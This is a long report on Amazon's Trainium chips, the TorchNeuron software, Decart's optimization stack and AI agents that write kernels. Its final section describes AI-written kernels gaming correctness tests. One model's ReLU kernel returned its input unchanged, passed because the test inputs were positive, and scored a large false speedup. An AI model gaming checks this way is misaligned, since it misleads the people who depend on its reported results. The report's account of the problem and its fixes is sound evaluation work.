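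Even then, the tensor engine sits idle, because softmax involves no matrix multiplication. A fused attention kernel would use it to multiply the next tiles of Q and K while the other engines compute the softmax. On Trainium, fusion therefore reduces idle time as well as trips to memory. A compiler has to find such overlaps automatically, and a person who knows the model can often find better ones.

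Nvidia's GPUs have been moving toward a similar design. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) points out that Nvidia added matrix units in its Volta generation, tile-moving hardware in Hopper, and a dedicated memory for running totals in Blackwell. Trainium's designers started from tiles instead of adding them to a chip built for thousands of threads. In the article's tests, Trainium reached its peak memory bandwidth even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs couldn't do. Amazon's engineers helped validate these experiments, but anyone can run the test programs.

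### What early users ran into

Trainium1 disappointed, and SemiAnalysis partly blamed software bugs that disrupted customers' work. Much of the later trouble came from Amazon's use of PyTorch/XLA, which connected the chip to PyTorch through Google's XLA compiler. PyTorch/XLA recorded operations until the program reached a marker, then compiled and ran them together, rather than running each one immediately.

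Researchers had to put markers throughout their code and could no longer run a model one operation at a time to find a mistake. PyTorch/XLA on Trainium also didn't support PyTorch's standard commands for dividing a model among chips, so users had to learn a separate set. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) concludes that moving a project from CUDA meant relearning how to write a training loop.

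As with AMD's chips, the burden was much heavier in training than in inference, because researchers keep changing their models and use a much wider range of PyTorch's features. Chen and Patel describe Trainium as historically very good for inference but a poor choice for research.

One developer complained in stronger terms in December 2025, calling the Neuron kit a nightmare in a forum discussion titled *Amazon launches Trainium3*, which the user thnaks had opened. The developer said that standard libraries worked only in Amazon's ready-made environments and failed as soon as users brought their own software. The developer would not consider Trainium until it had a proven record with PyTorch, and had repeatedly told AWS's sales staff so. This is one anonymous comment, but it is consistent with what SemiAnalysis's engineers found and with Amazon's decision to replace PyTorch/XLA.

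Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) reported in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Trainium3 also launched without the option to group as many cores as most researchers would have preferred. Amazon's software can group several of the chip's cores so that a program treats them as one, and the programmer does not have to divide the work among them. Kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic, the chip's most expert users, were content to program smaller groups.

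### How Anthropic came to write its own kernels

Amazon began investing in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2023. In November 2024, when Amazon committed another $4 billion, Anthropic named AWS its main partner for training. It also announced that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to the Neuron software, and working with Annapurna on future chips. According to an AWS announcement that TechPowerUp carried, Anthropic had by then started to adapt Claude to Trainium2 and planned to use hundreds of thousands of the chips, with more than five times the computing power of its previous cluster. In October 2026, Chen and Patel wrote that Anthropic was using both Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude and, in reinforcement learning, to generate the attempts from which a model learns.

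Anthropic could use NKI to work around the weaknesses of Amazon's compiler. A team that writes its own NKI kernels decides itself how to divide a model into tiles, which operations to fuse and how to keep the engines busy. Amazon introduced the language around the time of Trainium2 and worked with Stanford University to encourage its use, according to NAND Research.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how many chips a company uses. Suppose a team of kernel engineers costs $50 million a year. With 500,000 chips, that is $100 per chip, a small addition to the cost of running them. With 500 chips, it is $100,000 per chip, more than any likely discount on Trainium would save. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that the largest AI customers choose a cloud provider for scale, speed of delivery, partnership and price more than for advanced software. Anthropic could get those from Amazon and supply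 much of the missing software itself.

Anthropic's success with Trainium is good evidence that the hardware can run leading models. It is much weaker evidence that other customers can switch easily, partly because Anthropic had unusual access to the chip's designers and Amazon had a financial interest in making Anthropic's project work.

### TorchNeuron

For customers without such a team, Amazon replaced the software that connects Trainium to PyTorch. AWS (2025) announced on 16 December 2025 that PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version to use PyTorch/XLA on Trainium. Six days later, AWS released Neuron 2.27, which included private betas of PyTorch/XLA's replacement, TorchNeuron, and of the first open-source version of the NKI compiler. The public beta of TorchNeuron followed on 19 October 2026. It works with Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Amazon published its code under the Apache 2.0 license,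 which lets anyone change and reuse it.

TorchNeuron registers Trainium in PrivateUse1, a slot that PyTorch reserves for outside makers' hardware. PyTorch then treats the chip as another device and sends operations to Amazon's software. Developers can run a model on Trainium in two ways.

In eager mode, PyTorch runs one operation at a time. Amazon's software compiles each operation the first time it runs with a given input size and saves the result for reuse. If a program's inputs keep changing size, the software has to keep compiling new versions. The program doesn't wait for the chip to finish each operation, so operations can queue up. An optional feature, off by default, fuses operations in this queue where it can. AWS warns that fusion can slightly change numerical results. If a developer prints an intermediate value to look for a mistake, the software has to produce that value immediately,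 so it may lose a chance to fuse the operation with later ones.

The second way is `torch.compile`, the PyTorch 2 feature that records a program's operations as a graph. For training, PyTorch makes one graph for the forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and another for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Amazon's software translates each graph into StableHLO, optimizes it for Trainium and produces a single executable file. It doesn't use TorchInductor, the part of PyTorch 2 that chooses which operations to fuse and generates Triton code for GPUs. Trainium users therefore depend on Amazon's compiler for optimizations that TorchInductor can provide on other chips.

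In compiled mode, an unsupported operation stops the compilation by default, whereas in eager mode it only falls back to the host computer's processor. A milder problem occurs when a program chooses its next step based on a number it has just calculated. The recorder then usually ends one graph and begins another. The program still gives the right answer, but the compiler can't fuse operations across the two graphs.

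### What the "single configuration change" covers

Annapurna Labs said developers could run PyTorch code on Trainium with one configuration change and no rewriting, according to Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026). *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows an ordinary training loop in which only one line changes, from `MyModel()` to `MyModel().to('neuron')`.

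For a standard model this is close to accurate, and code that never names a particular maker's chip needs no change at all. Other programs take more work:

| What the program contains | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| A standard PyTorch model | Place the model and its input data on the `neuron` device |
| A compiled model | Also select Amazon's compiler, usually in one line |
| Custom CUDA kernels | Replace them with standard PyTorch operations or rewrite them in NKI |
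| A custom kernel used in training | Write a second kernel, or other code, for the backward pass |
| 64-bit floating-point numbers | Check that the results are still accurate, because Trainium uses 32 bits |
| 8-bit floating-point numbers | Use Trainium3, because TorchNeuron doesn't support them on Trainium2 |
| Matrices divided among several chips | Choose how many Trainium cores share each one |
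| The company's own system for serving models | Adapt that system, or move to a supported one such as vLLM |

Even standard operations have sometimes given different answers on Amazon's chips. A signed 8-bit whole number can't exceed 127. When a program converts a larger whole number, such as 130, to this format, PyTorch on an ordinary processor wraps around to negative numbers and returns −126. Until October 2026, Amazon's compiler returned 127 instead. Few models depend on this conversion, but those that do could produce wrong results without any error message. AWS (2026) listed the correction among the changes in Neuron 2.33.

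The same release changed several things that earlier users had relied on. Developers had to replace some of the loops in their NKI kernels, so a customer who wrote kernels in the summer of 2026 may have had to revise them in the fall. Two of Amazon's ready-made matrix kernels also switched to a different 8-bit format by default, which alters results without raising an error. Such changes are normal in young software, but they make switching to Trainium more work for as long as they continue.

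Developers who had adapted their code to PyTorch/XLA also have to move it again. With Neuron 2.34, the next release, Amazon will end support for inference through the old software on Trainium2 and Trainium3. It tells users to move their training code as well.

### The first tests

Chen and Patel reported on 23 October that engineers at SemiAnalysis had used Trainium3 systems for a couple of weeks, with TorchNeuron and with TorchTitan, PyTorch's software for large training runs. The engineers enjoyed working with the software and thought Amazon had chosen the right direction, but they ran into a couple of bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA.

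They also praised two things that AMD had lacked in 2024. Amazon tests its software automatically on up to 80,000 processor cores, which makes it more likely to catch errors before customers do. They also considered its profiler, a tool that shows what each engine is doing at each moment, better than Nvidia's or AMD's. A good profiler is especially important on Trainium because the programmer is responsible for overlapping the engines' work.

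More than 30 customers used TorchNeuron before its public release, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026). They include Cartesia, which makes voice models, and the Lieber Institute, which studies brain development, according to 최's *AWS, 파이토치 AI 코드 그대로 돌린다⋯'토치뉴런' 공개* (2026). This shows some interest outside the largest laboratories. Neither report gives the speeds these customers got, the time they spent moving their models, or the number that switched from Nvidia chips.

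A month later, Trainium3 did well in SemiAnalysis's AgentX inference benchmark, which replays real sessions with coding agents and compares how much work different systems do for their cost. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, but that it could still improve how long users wait for the first token.

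The result is strong evidence that good software for Trainium exists, at least for this kind of work. The median request in the first set of sessions had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to services that write long answers to short questions. The cost figures cover owning and running the machines, while AWS's customers pay rent set by Amazon. Amazon submitted the results itself, using vLLM, a popular program for serving models that its engineers had spent months adapting to Trainium, so a customer who changes one line in an unusual model shouldn't expect the same advantage.

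### The tuning that remains

Amazon's software updates in 2026 showed that its earlier software had not used Trainium's full speed. In July, Amazon released a new version of vLLM for Trainium. In August, an update raised the number of tokens that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS could produce in a given time by up to 50%. In October, another update made the largest GPT-OSS model up to 2.5 times as fast as before. If both gains applied in full to the same setup, the same chips would have produced tokens 3.75 times as fast in October as in July. These are best cases, and a different model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gained at most 25% in August and 38% in October. Even so, a customer who judged Trainium by its speed in July could have underestimated the chip.

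Many of these improvements depend on kernels for particular models. From July to October, Amazon added 52 kernels to its NKI library, nearly all experimental. They include some for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 and a form of attention used in the Kimi models. In compiled mode, TorchNeuron can include NKI kernels in a larger graph, so one good kernel can speed up a model otherwise written in plain PyTorch. But someone first has to find the slow part, write the kernel and check its results.

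Besides working on kernels, a company serving a large model has to decide how to divide it among chips, how many users' requests to process together, and whether to use separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers. A choice that raises total output may make each user wait longer. The best settings depend on the model and the traffic. Trainium3SR adds another decision because it uses different kinds of chip for prompts and answers.

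Amazon has started to automate some of this. In April 2026, AWS released a set of instructions and tools that help AI coding agents write, correct and measure NKI kernels (AWS, 2026). Later versions can move a model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, to Amazon's version of vLLM, and plan how to divide a model among chips before anyone rents the hardware. Chen and Patel say AI agents have also sped up the Neuron team's own work.

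TorchNeuron has therefore reduced the work needed to get a model running on Trainium much more than the work needed to make it run well. Optimization software addresses the latter, which Decart had been working on with Amazon since 2025.

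## 2023 to July 2026: Decart's optimization software and what it has been shown to do

Decart became known for AI models that alter live video, but it sold optimization software first. Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and registered the company in September 2023. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, counts Leitersdorf's younger brother Orian, the chief scientist, as the third founder. Decart's first product made Nvidia chips more efficient and had attracted a multimillion-dollar customer by December 2023, according to *Inside Decart* (2025), published by the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Shalev told the newspaper that everyone urged the founders to continue with that work, but that they wanted to build something bigger.

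In October 2024 Decart released Oasis, a game resembling Minecraft in which an AI model, instead of a game engine, generated each picture from the previous ones and the player's keystrokes. A million people used it within three days. Decart (2024) announced its first $21 million of outside funding at the same time, and said its optimization platform made AI models ten times as efficient and kept training runs going when hardware failed. The company later named this platform the Decart Optimization Stack, or DOS.

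Investors valued Decart at a reported $500 million that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024), and at $3.1 billion in August 2025. Meanwhile, Decart licensed its software to cloud providers and AI laboratories that it did not name. Revenue estimates differ widely. *Meet The First AI Unicorn In Israel!* (2025), from Technion, the university where Leitersdorf studied, put revenue from speeding up GPUs at tens of millions of dollars. Contrary Research cites an estimate of $1 million to $10 million for the whole company at about the same time.

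Decart's second family of models edits live video. MirageLSD came out in mid-2025, and its successor, Lucy, can change a person's clothes or surroundings during a video call. Lucy 2 followed in January 2026 and Lucy 2.5 in July, both running at 30 frames a second in full HD. Oasis 3, released in June 2026, simulates driving scenes for developers of self-driving cars, though in tests some cars passed through objects. All these models run on DOS and provide most of the public evidence about it.

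### Why live video needs unusual software

Decart's video models start each frame as random noise and clean it up in several passes. Each frame depends on the ones before it, so the chip can't generate a long stretch of video at once. In its technical report on MirageLSD, Decart set a limit of 40 milliseconds per frame, which allows about 24 frames a second.

Much of that time can be wasted between kernels. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research laboratory, describes this problem for a small language model serving one user on an Nvidia H100. vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, split each pass through the model into about a hundred kernels. The chip did no useful work while each kernel started up and shut down, and the programs used at most half of the chip's memory bandwidth.

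If each kernel wastes 10 microseconds and a video frame takes four passes of 100 kernels, the waste adds up to 4 milliseconds per frame. That is 10% of a 40-millisecond budget but 40% of a 10-millisecond one. The same delay would have little effect on a service that processes large batches.

Hazy Research's solution was a megakernel, which fuses the whole pass into one kernel. Decart cited this work and used similar techniques for MirageLSD on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. It also built the communication between GPUs into the kernels, so the chips could exchange data while still calculating.

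### What is public about DOS

In its May 2026 funding announcement, Decart listed the main parts of DOS as hardware-aware model design, kernel tools, its own compilers and inference optimization. According to Decart's product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, DOS sits between the model and the chip and tunes the kernels, the compiler and the software that schedules work while the model runs. Customers can add it to their existing systems.

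According to Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2*, engineers ran many tiny tests on an accelerator to learn how many clock cycles each operation took, then designed the video model around the results. As with MirageLSD, they also used megakernels.

Designing a model around a chip can save a lot of work. On Trainium, for example, a matrix of 1,300 by 1,300 needs 11 blocks of 128 by 128 in each direction, and the last block in each row and column is mostly empty. Trimming the matrix to 1,280 by 1,280 reduces the total from 121 blocks to 100, which could save up to 17% of the time while making the model only slightly smaller. Decart similarly adjusted the sizes of MirageLSD's parts to suit Nvidia's GPUs.

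Decart also reduced the amount of calculation its models needed. For MirageLSD, it trained smaller models to imitate larger ones in fewer passes. Decart's *Lucy 2.5* describes a form of attention that skips redundant calculations. It also describes the use of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which made some operations up to four times as fast.

Orian Leitersdorf explained the Trainium version in a December 2025 talk, and Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Trainium's cores had working buffers large enough to hold Decart's intermediate results throughout the model. Decart's engineers wrote the code in NKI, and it exchanged data between chips without interrupting the calculation.

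Decart has not published details of how DOS works, and it is unclear whether DOS replaces the chipmakers' compilers or works alongside them, according to CBINEWS's *亚马逊7.5亿美元买下Decart核心资产，它能提升AI模型效率* (2026). The recent research listed on Decart's website in November 2026 covers video and language models but not the design of DOS. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the tuning is automatic and how much depends on Decart's engineers. This matters to a buyer because software can serve thousands of customers at once, far more than a small team of specialists could.

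Published results give some idea of what fusion in DOS could achieve. *MPK*, a compiler that turns a language model into a single megakernel, cut response time by a factor of up to 1.7 compared with systems that use separate kernels. Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers*, fused one part of a language model more deeply and gained up to 13.2% on an H100 over SGLang, which was already well optimized. Gains of eight or a hundred times must therefore come largely from something other than fusion, such as a redesigned model, smaller number formats, a newer chip or a slow baseline.

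### The performance figures

Five figures appear most often in accounts of Decart's software. The latency figure comes from an AWS page of statements by Trainium customers, and the other four come from Decart's May 2026 announcement.

| Result | Workload | Baseline | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens a second | AI agents, model not named | An "industry average" of around 200 | Decart |
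| Up to 100 frames a second | Full-HD video and world models | None | Decart |
| More than 100 times the cost efficiency | Not specified | None | Decart |
| More than 80% MFU | Lucy 2 on Trainium3 | None | Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Amazon's Annapurna Labs |
| Latency of 10 milliseconds | Live video on Trainium, early test | 40 milliseconds | Dean Leitersdorf |

All five come from companies with a commercial interest in the result, and none came with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

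**Tokens per second.** The industry average is a weak baseline for Decart's claimed eightfold gain, because speed depends heavily on the model. Decart gives a speed of 1,500 tokens a second on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The cloud company Crusoe reached 430 on the far larger Kimi models, and changing a single kernel contributed about 40 of those, according to Crusoe's *430 tokens per second*. Decart also claims on its product page that DOS responds to each user up to three times as fast as "leading systems." That comparison is closer to the choice a customer faces, though the page doesn't name the systems.

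**Cost efficiency.** The hundredfold claim may come from Oasis. Calcalist reported that most video generators cost around $100 an hour to run, while Oasis cost 25 cents, a 400-fold difference. But Oasis was a different model from the others, built to be cheap to run, so the saving can't all be due to better kernels. Decart's prices suggest a smaller difference for later models. Its product page lists live video at $0.01 per second, or $36 an hour, about a third of the $100 reported for most generators. That price includes profit and other expenses, so it doesn't disprove the claim about cost.

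A model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 80% is very high by most standards. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from the cloud company Lambda, puts most large training runs at 35% to 45% and reports that Lambda's engineers got above 60% by tuning language models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. However, a high MFU is easier to reach with video, because the model processes all the positions in a frame together, much as a language model does during prefill.

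Trainium3 also deserves some of the credit. Chen and colleagues list high MFU among its strengths, and Amazon says another startup, Odyssey, reached 80% on it with a world model. Bshara's statement doesn't specify the number format, and it is unclear whether Decart measured training or inference. In the transcript of his talk, Orian Leitersdorf mentions porting the models "to train on Trainium3," but this could easily be a transcription error for "to Trainium3."

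**Latency and frame rate.** A camera recording 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds. If the software handles one frame at a time and takes 40 milliseconds for each, it falls behind. At 10 milliseconds, it keeps up and leaves 23 milliseconds for other work, such as compressing the video. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that the test didn't measure the full delay a viewer would notice.

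In the original statement on AWS's page, Dean Leitersdorf attributes the results to Trainium's design. Along with the fall in latency, he reports up to four times as many frames and twice the cost efficiency "compared to top GPUs." The 40-millisecond figure is therefore probably for a GPU and the 10-millisecond figure for Trainium. Leitersdorf's interview in Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future* supports this reading. He said that Decart had reached at most 26 frames a second on a GPU, or about 38 milliseconds per frame, and was approaching 101 on Trainium, or about 10 milliseconds per frame.

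The latency figures, the fourfold gain and the 100 frames a second may therefore all describe the same result. Decart had already optimized its models for GPUs, so the test compares two chips, each running Decart's software. It doesn't show how much DOS speeds up a chip.

Orian Leitersdorf said in his talk that Lucy 2 ran twice as fast on Trainium2 as on the best GPUs, and twice as fast again on Trainium3, which would account for the fourfold gain. The second doubling is about what the hardware alone would provide, because Trainium3's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly twice Trainium2's. If the frame rate rose fourfold and cost efficiency twofold in the same test, the Trainium system cost about twice as much per hour as the GPU system.

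The statement doesn't name the GPU or give the picture quality. Other companies have also run this type of model well on Trainium. In July 2026, Yotta Labs' *Difflet* described software that ran six existing image and video models on Trainium, with up to 4.1 times the output per dollar of an H100. Yotta Labs was promoting its own product and compared Trainium with an older GPU, but its results suggest that Decart's success on Trainium did not depend entirely on DOS.

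### Cutting months of tuning to weeks

Tuning a model for another chip can take months. Decart says DOS cuts this to a few weeks, making it cheaper to move work between chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). This is the Decart claim most directly relevant to Nvidia's software advantage.

Tuning time matters because companies keep replacing their models. Suppose a company could save $600,000 a month by moving a model to a cheaper chip, its tuning team costs $500,000 a month, and it will replace the model in nine months. If tuning takes six months, the company spends $3 million on it and saves only $1.8 million in the remaining three months, for a loss of $1.2 million. If tuning takes one month, the company spends $500,000 and saves $4.8 million, for a gain of $4.3 million before it pays for DOS. Faster tuning can therefore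 make a switch worthwhile even if the model ends up running no faster than it would after slower tuning.

Decart's own move to Trainium is the best-documented case, but it doesn't show how long such a move usually takes. The company ran entirely on Nvidia GPUs until an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference in the summer of 2025. That December, he demonstrated the video model on stage at an Amazon conference. Calcalist reports that Amazon's invitation came weeks after the first results and 26 days before the event, but doesn't say how long Decart spent tuning. Decart also had early access to Trainium3 and worked closely with Annapurna Labs engineers, which most customers couldn't expect.

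A more serious problem with using Lucy 2 as evidence is that Decart adapted the model's architecture to take full advantage of Trainium's design, according to its May announcement. Decart could do this because it owned the model and was still developing it. The promise on the product page, however, is that "the same model" will run faster on any accelerator and be able to move between them.

A customer who changes the size of a finished model's layers or removes some of its weights usually has to retrain at least part of it, then check that its answers are still as good. The new dimensions may also suit the old chip less well, making it harder to move back. Lucy 2 is good evidence that Decart can fit a model to one chip, but it doesn't show that DOS can move an unchanged model from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and run it well on both.

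The speed on gpt-oss-120b is better evidence on this point, because OpenAI designed that model and Decart did not. However, the product page doesn't identify the chip used for that result. It lists an eightfold gain in tokens for Google's TPU and a thirtyfold gain in frames for Trainium, each against an unnamed baseline, and has a separate chart for Nvidia GPUs. A convincing test would run the same model on all three types of chip, with the same weights and output quality, and compare each result with the best anyone has achieved on that chip.

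Skill in fitting models to chips is still valuable to a laboratory that often designs new models, because the laboratory can choose the next model's dimensions to suit the hardware it plans to use. The skill is less useful to a company that runs someone else's model or has already trained its own.

### Why Nvidia invested

On 18 May 2026, Decart announced that it had raised $300 million in a round led by Radical Ventures. SiliconANGLE put the valuation at nearly $4 billion. New investors included Nvidia and the venture arms of Adobe, Toyota and eBay. Decart said Amazon took part as a strategic customer. Verdict lists Amazon as an investor, but Decart does not.

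Amazon and Decart had signed a commercial agreement and planned to market Decart's models together. Leitersdorf said in December 2025 that Decart was already among the largest customers for Amazon's AI chips, after Anthropic. Nvidia was therefore investing in a company that promoted a rival's chip and sold software to help other companies use it.

Decart said Nvidia supported its combined work on hardware, models and products, which would make it possible to run AI systems for the physical world on a large scale. Such systems need a lot of computing power, so Nvidia could benefit from a larger market even if Amazon supplied part of it. Nvidia also develops its own world models, called Cosmos.

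According to The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M*, Nvidia had committed over $40 billion to shares in AI companies in 2026. In many of the smaller deals, the company that received the money also made a long-term commitment to Nvidia's GPUs, so some of the investment returned to Nvidia as sales. The article calls Decart a sharper test of this pattern because its software also runs on Trainium and TPUs. It does not mention any commitment by Decart to buy GPUs.

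Nvidia may also have wanted to influence software that works on many chips, rather than leave it to competitors. The website Hebrew Media suggests this motive but cites no evidence from Nvidia. Contrary Research mentions a reported attempt by Nvidia to buy the whole company later that summer, which makes the motive more plausible.

There is also a simpler explanation for Nvidia's investment, which doesn't assume that Nvidia was worried about Trainium. DOS began as software for Nvidia's chips and still makes them more productive, so it gives customers a reason to keep using them, even though it also makes it easier to switch to other chips. Two months after the investment, Decart released Lucy 2.5 with support for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format.

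## 2025 and 2026: other ways of moving AI work off Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's response

Decart was one of several groups trying to make AI code less dependent on Nvidia. Google and AMD were improving how PyTorch ran on their own chips, and Modular was building a compiler for several makers' GPUs. By late 2026, AI models could also write kernels that ran faster than some of the best expert-written ones.

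### PyTorch on Google's TPUs

Google had a mature chip and compiler, but using them through PyTorch "has always been difficult," its engineering lead Lee Howes said in an article in The Stack. Google first tried to fix this in 2020 with PyTorch/XLA, which Amazon also used for Trainium. TPU users had much the same trouble with it as Trainium users, and also had to wait a long time for the compiler.

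In mid-2025, Google and Meta's PyTorch team started over on software for running PyTorch on Google's TPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) described the new software in April 2026, and Google published the code on 20 October, a day after Amazon released TorchNeuron. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron work in similar ways. According to Simpson's *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), a developer can run a program in eager or compiled mode after changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. At release, about 450 PyTorch operations had TPU versions, and some of Google's largest cloud customers already used the software for training and inference.

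The TorchTPU team ran the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face without adapting them. In the 2023 study described earlier, 44% of a sample of PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests on a TPU. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 study tested single functions rather than whole models, but functional portability has clearly improved a lot.

The team says that changing one word will not give a TPU's best speed, because a model's matrix sizes, operations and way of dividing work among chips may suit a GPU better. Custom kernels also remain specific to the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. TorchTPU mainly saves work in the layers above the kernels, where the developers of vLLM and SGLang can reuse the model code they wrote for other chips. New models should therefore reach TPUs sooner.

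### AMD's ROCm and Modular's compiler

AMD has an easier task than Google or Amazon because its accelerators are GPUs, like Nvidia's. Its version of PyTorch accepts "cuda" as the name of an AMD chip, so a standard program needs no changes. Triton kernels often run on AMD's chips too, though developers may have to retune them. AMD released version 7 of its ROCm software in September 2025, with support for its MI350 chips and for smaller number formats. The next month, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. The deal is a strong endorsement of the hardware but weaker evidence about ROCm, because a customer of OpenAI's size can write its own kernels, as Anthropic did for Trainium.

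Modular wants to replace the chipmakers' software. Its engineers write kernels in Mojo, a language that resembles Python, and leave choices such as tile size as parameters for Modular's compiler to fill in for each chip. The compiler generates the machine code without CUDA's or AMD's libraries. By September 2025, when investors valued the company at $1.6 billion, it supported GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Engineers still have to find good settings for each new chip and write separate code where the designs differ too much to share it. Customers also have to trust a small company to keep up with every chipmaker's releases.

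All of these approaches depend on people who can write fast kernels, and such people are scarce. AI models could remove that limit.

### How an AI model learns to tune Trainium

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2025, made it possible to compare models at this work. A model receives PyTorch code and has to write a CUDA kernel that computes the same result faster. The benchmark has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. At first, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks.

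Those models had to write each kernel without seeing how it performed, but later systems let a model test its work and try again. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, AWS and other institutions, describes one such system for Trainium that divides the work among three AI agents. A planner reads measurements of a kernel and proposes a change, an executor writes the new code, and a summarizer records which changes helped. In each round, the system starts from six kernels, makes 12 plans for each and tries every plan twice. It tests the resulting 144 kernels on real chips, keeps the best six and repeats the process 16 times.

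In one case, the planner flagged a kernel that was moving too much data. The kernel swapped the rows and columns of the same block 16 times, once for each pass through a loop. The executor moved the swap outside the loop and stored the result, so the chip did the swap only once. A human expert would recognize this as a standard trick, but someone has to find each place where it applies.

The researchers tested AccelOpt on 14 kernels from language models, most of which Amazon's compiler had generated. Average speed rose from 49% to 61% of the hardware's limit on the first Trainium and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. Amazon's programming guide contains a series of hand-tuned versions of one kernel, the fastest of which reached 52.7% of the limit. AccelOpt started from the slowest version and reached 54.6%. A run on all 14 kernels with one of OpenAI's open models cost $139 in model fees, or about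 $10 per kernel.

AccelOpt did poorly on a small matrix multiplication whose inner dimension was 64, half the width of Trainium's matrix unit, and produced no correct kernels in three consecutive rounds. It also worked on one core at a time, so it did not address communication between chips, which is a large part of the work in big models.

### Amazon's agents on Nvidia's chips

A year later, an Amazon team used much stronger models on a competitor's hardware. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write kernels for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, with more than a thousand agent sessions running at once. They used Nvidia's public benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, which consists of 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models.

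The benchmark compares each kernel with the fastest time the hardware could theoretically allow:

score = (baseline time − limit) ÷ [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

Suppose Nvidia's PyTorch baseline takes 10 microseconds and the limit is 2. A kernel that also takes 10 microseconds scores 8 ÷ (8 + 8), or 0.5. One that takes 4 microseconds scores 8 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.8. A kernel that reaches the limit scores 1, and one that gives a wrong answer scores zero.

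By 11 November 2026, Amazon's kernels ranked first on all three of the public leaderboards the team had entered, with average scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. Across the boards' 209 problems, the kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline, though two were slower than it. Kernels for large plain matrix multiplications and whole model layers remained furthest from the hardware's limit.

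The agents started each problem with only the PyTorch code and a description of the inputs. One agent, the controller, looked through an archive of every correct kernel so far, picked one to improve and suggested a direction. Other agents then wrote and timed the new versions. The archive was useful because a slow kernel sometimes led to a fast one. On one problem, the best kernel was 9.7 times as fast as the baseline when the controller asked for a new attention step that used Blackwell's latest matrix hardware. The first version was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. One agent fixed a problem with how it stored intermediate values, and another combined it with the best kernel, which raised the speed to 14 times the baseline. Later kernels built on that slow first version eventually reached 27 times the baseline.

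Adding agents didn't always help. Early in the project, agents waited for GPUs that were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling. After the team fixed this and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels an hour. If testing is the bottleneck, companies with many chips of their own, such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia, have an advantage over startups that sell optimization software.

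Other 2026 studies found that agents could match or beat experts, though by smaller margins when the comparison was strict. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues used general coding agents and about 1.9 billion tokens to write three kernels for the B200. One was 1,101 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version, mostly because that version was slow. The better result is that all three clearly beat FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. The kernels in *ForgeKernel* (2026) were on average 1.10 times as fast as those from expert libraries and other AI systems across 25 configurations.

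### How generated kernels pass tests without being useful

The usual test of a kernel is to run it on random numbers and compare its output with PyTorch's. A kernel can pass this test and still be wrong, or be correct without containing any useful new code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, that simply returned its input unchanged. Because KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, the output was always right, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup.

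| What the kernel did | Why it scored well | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Returned its input unchanged | All test numbers were positive | Test again with negative numbers |
| Called an existing library routine | The answer was correct | Disable the new kernel and see whether the answer changes |
| Used a faster, slightly less precise number format | The PyTorch version used the slower format | Let both use the faster format |
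| Rounded intermediate results too coarsely | Errors stayed small at the official input sizes | Test other sizes |

*KernelBench-Verified* added tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and let PyTorch use the faster format, which developers can turn on with one line of code. GPT-5.5's average result fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the fairer baseline rather than from incorrect kernels. The models had five tries at each task but couldn't see how earlier tries had performed, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their work.

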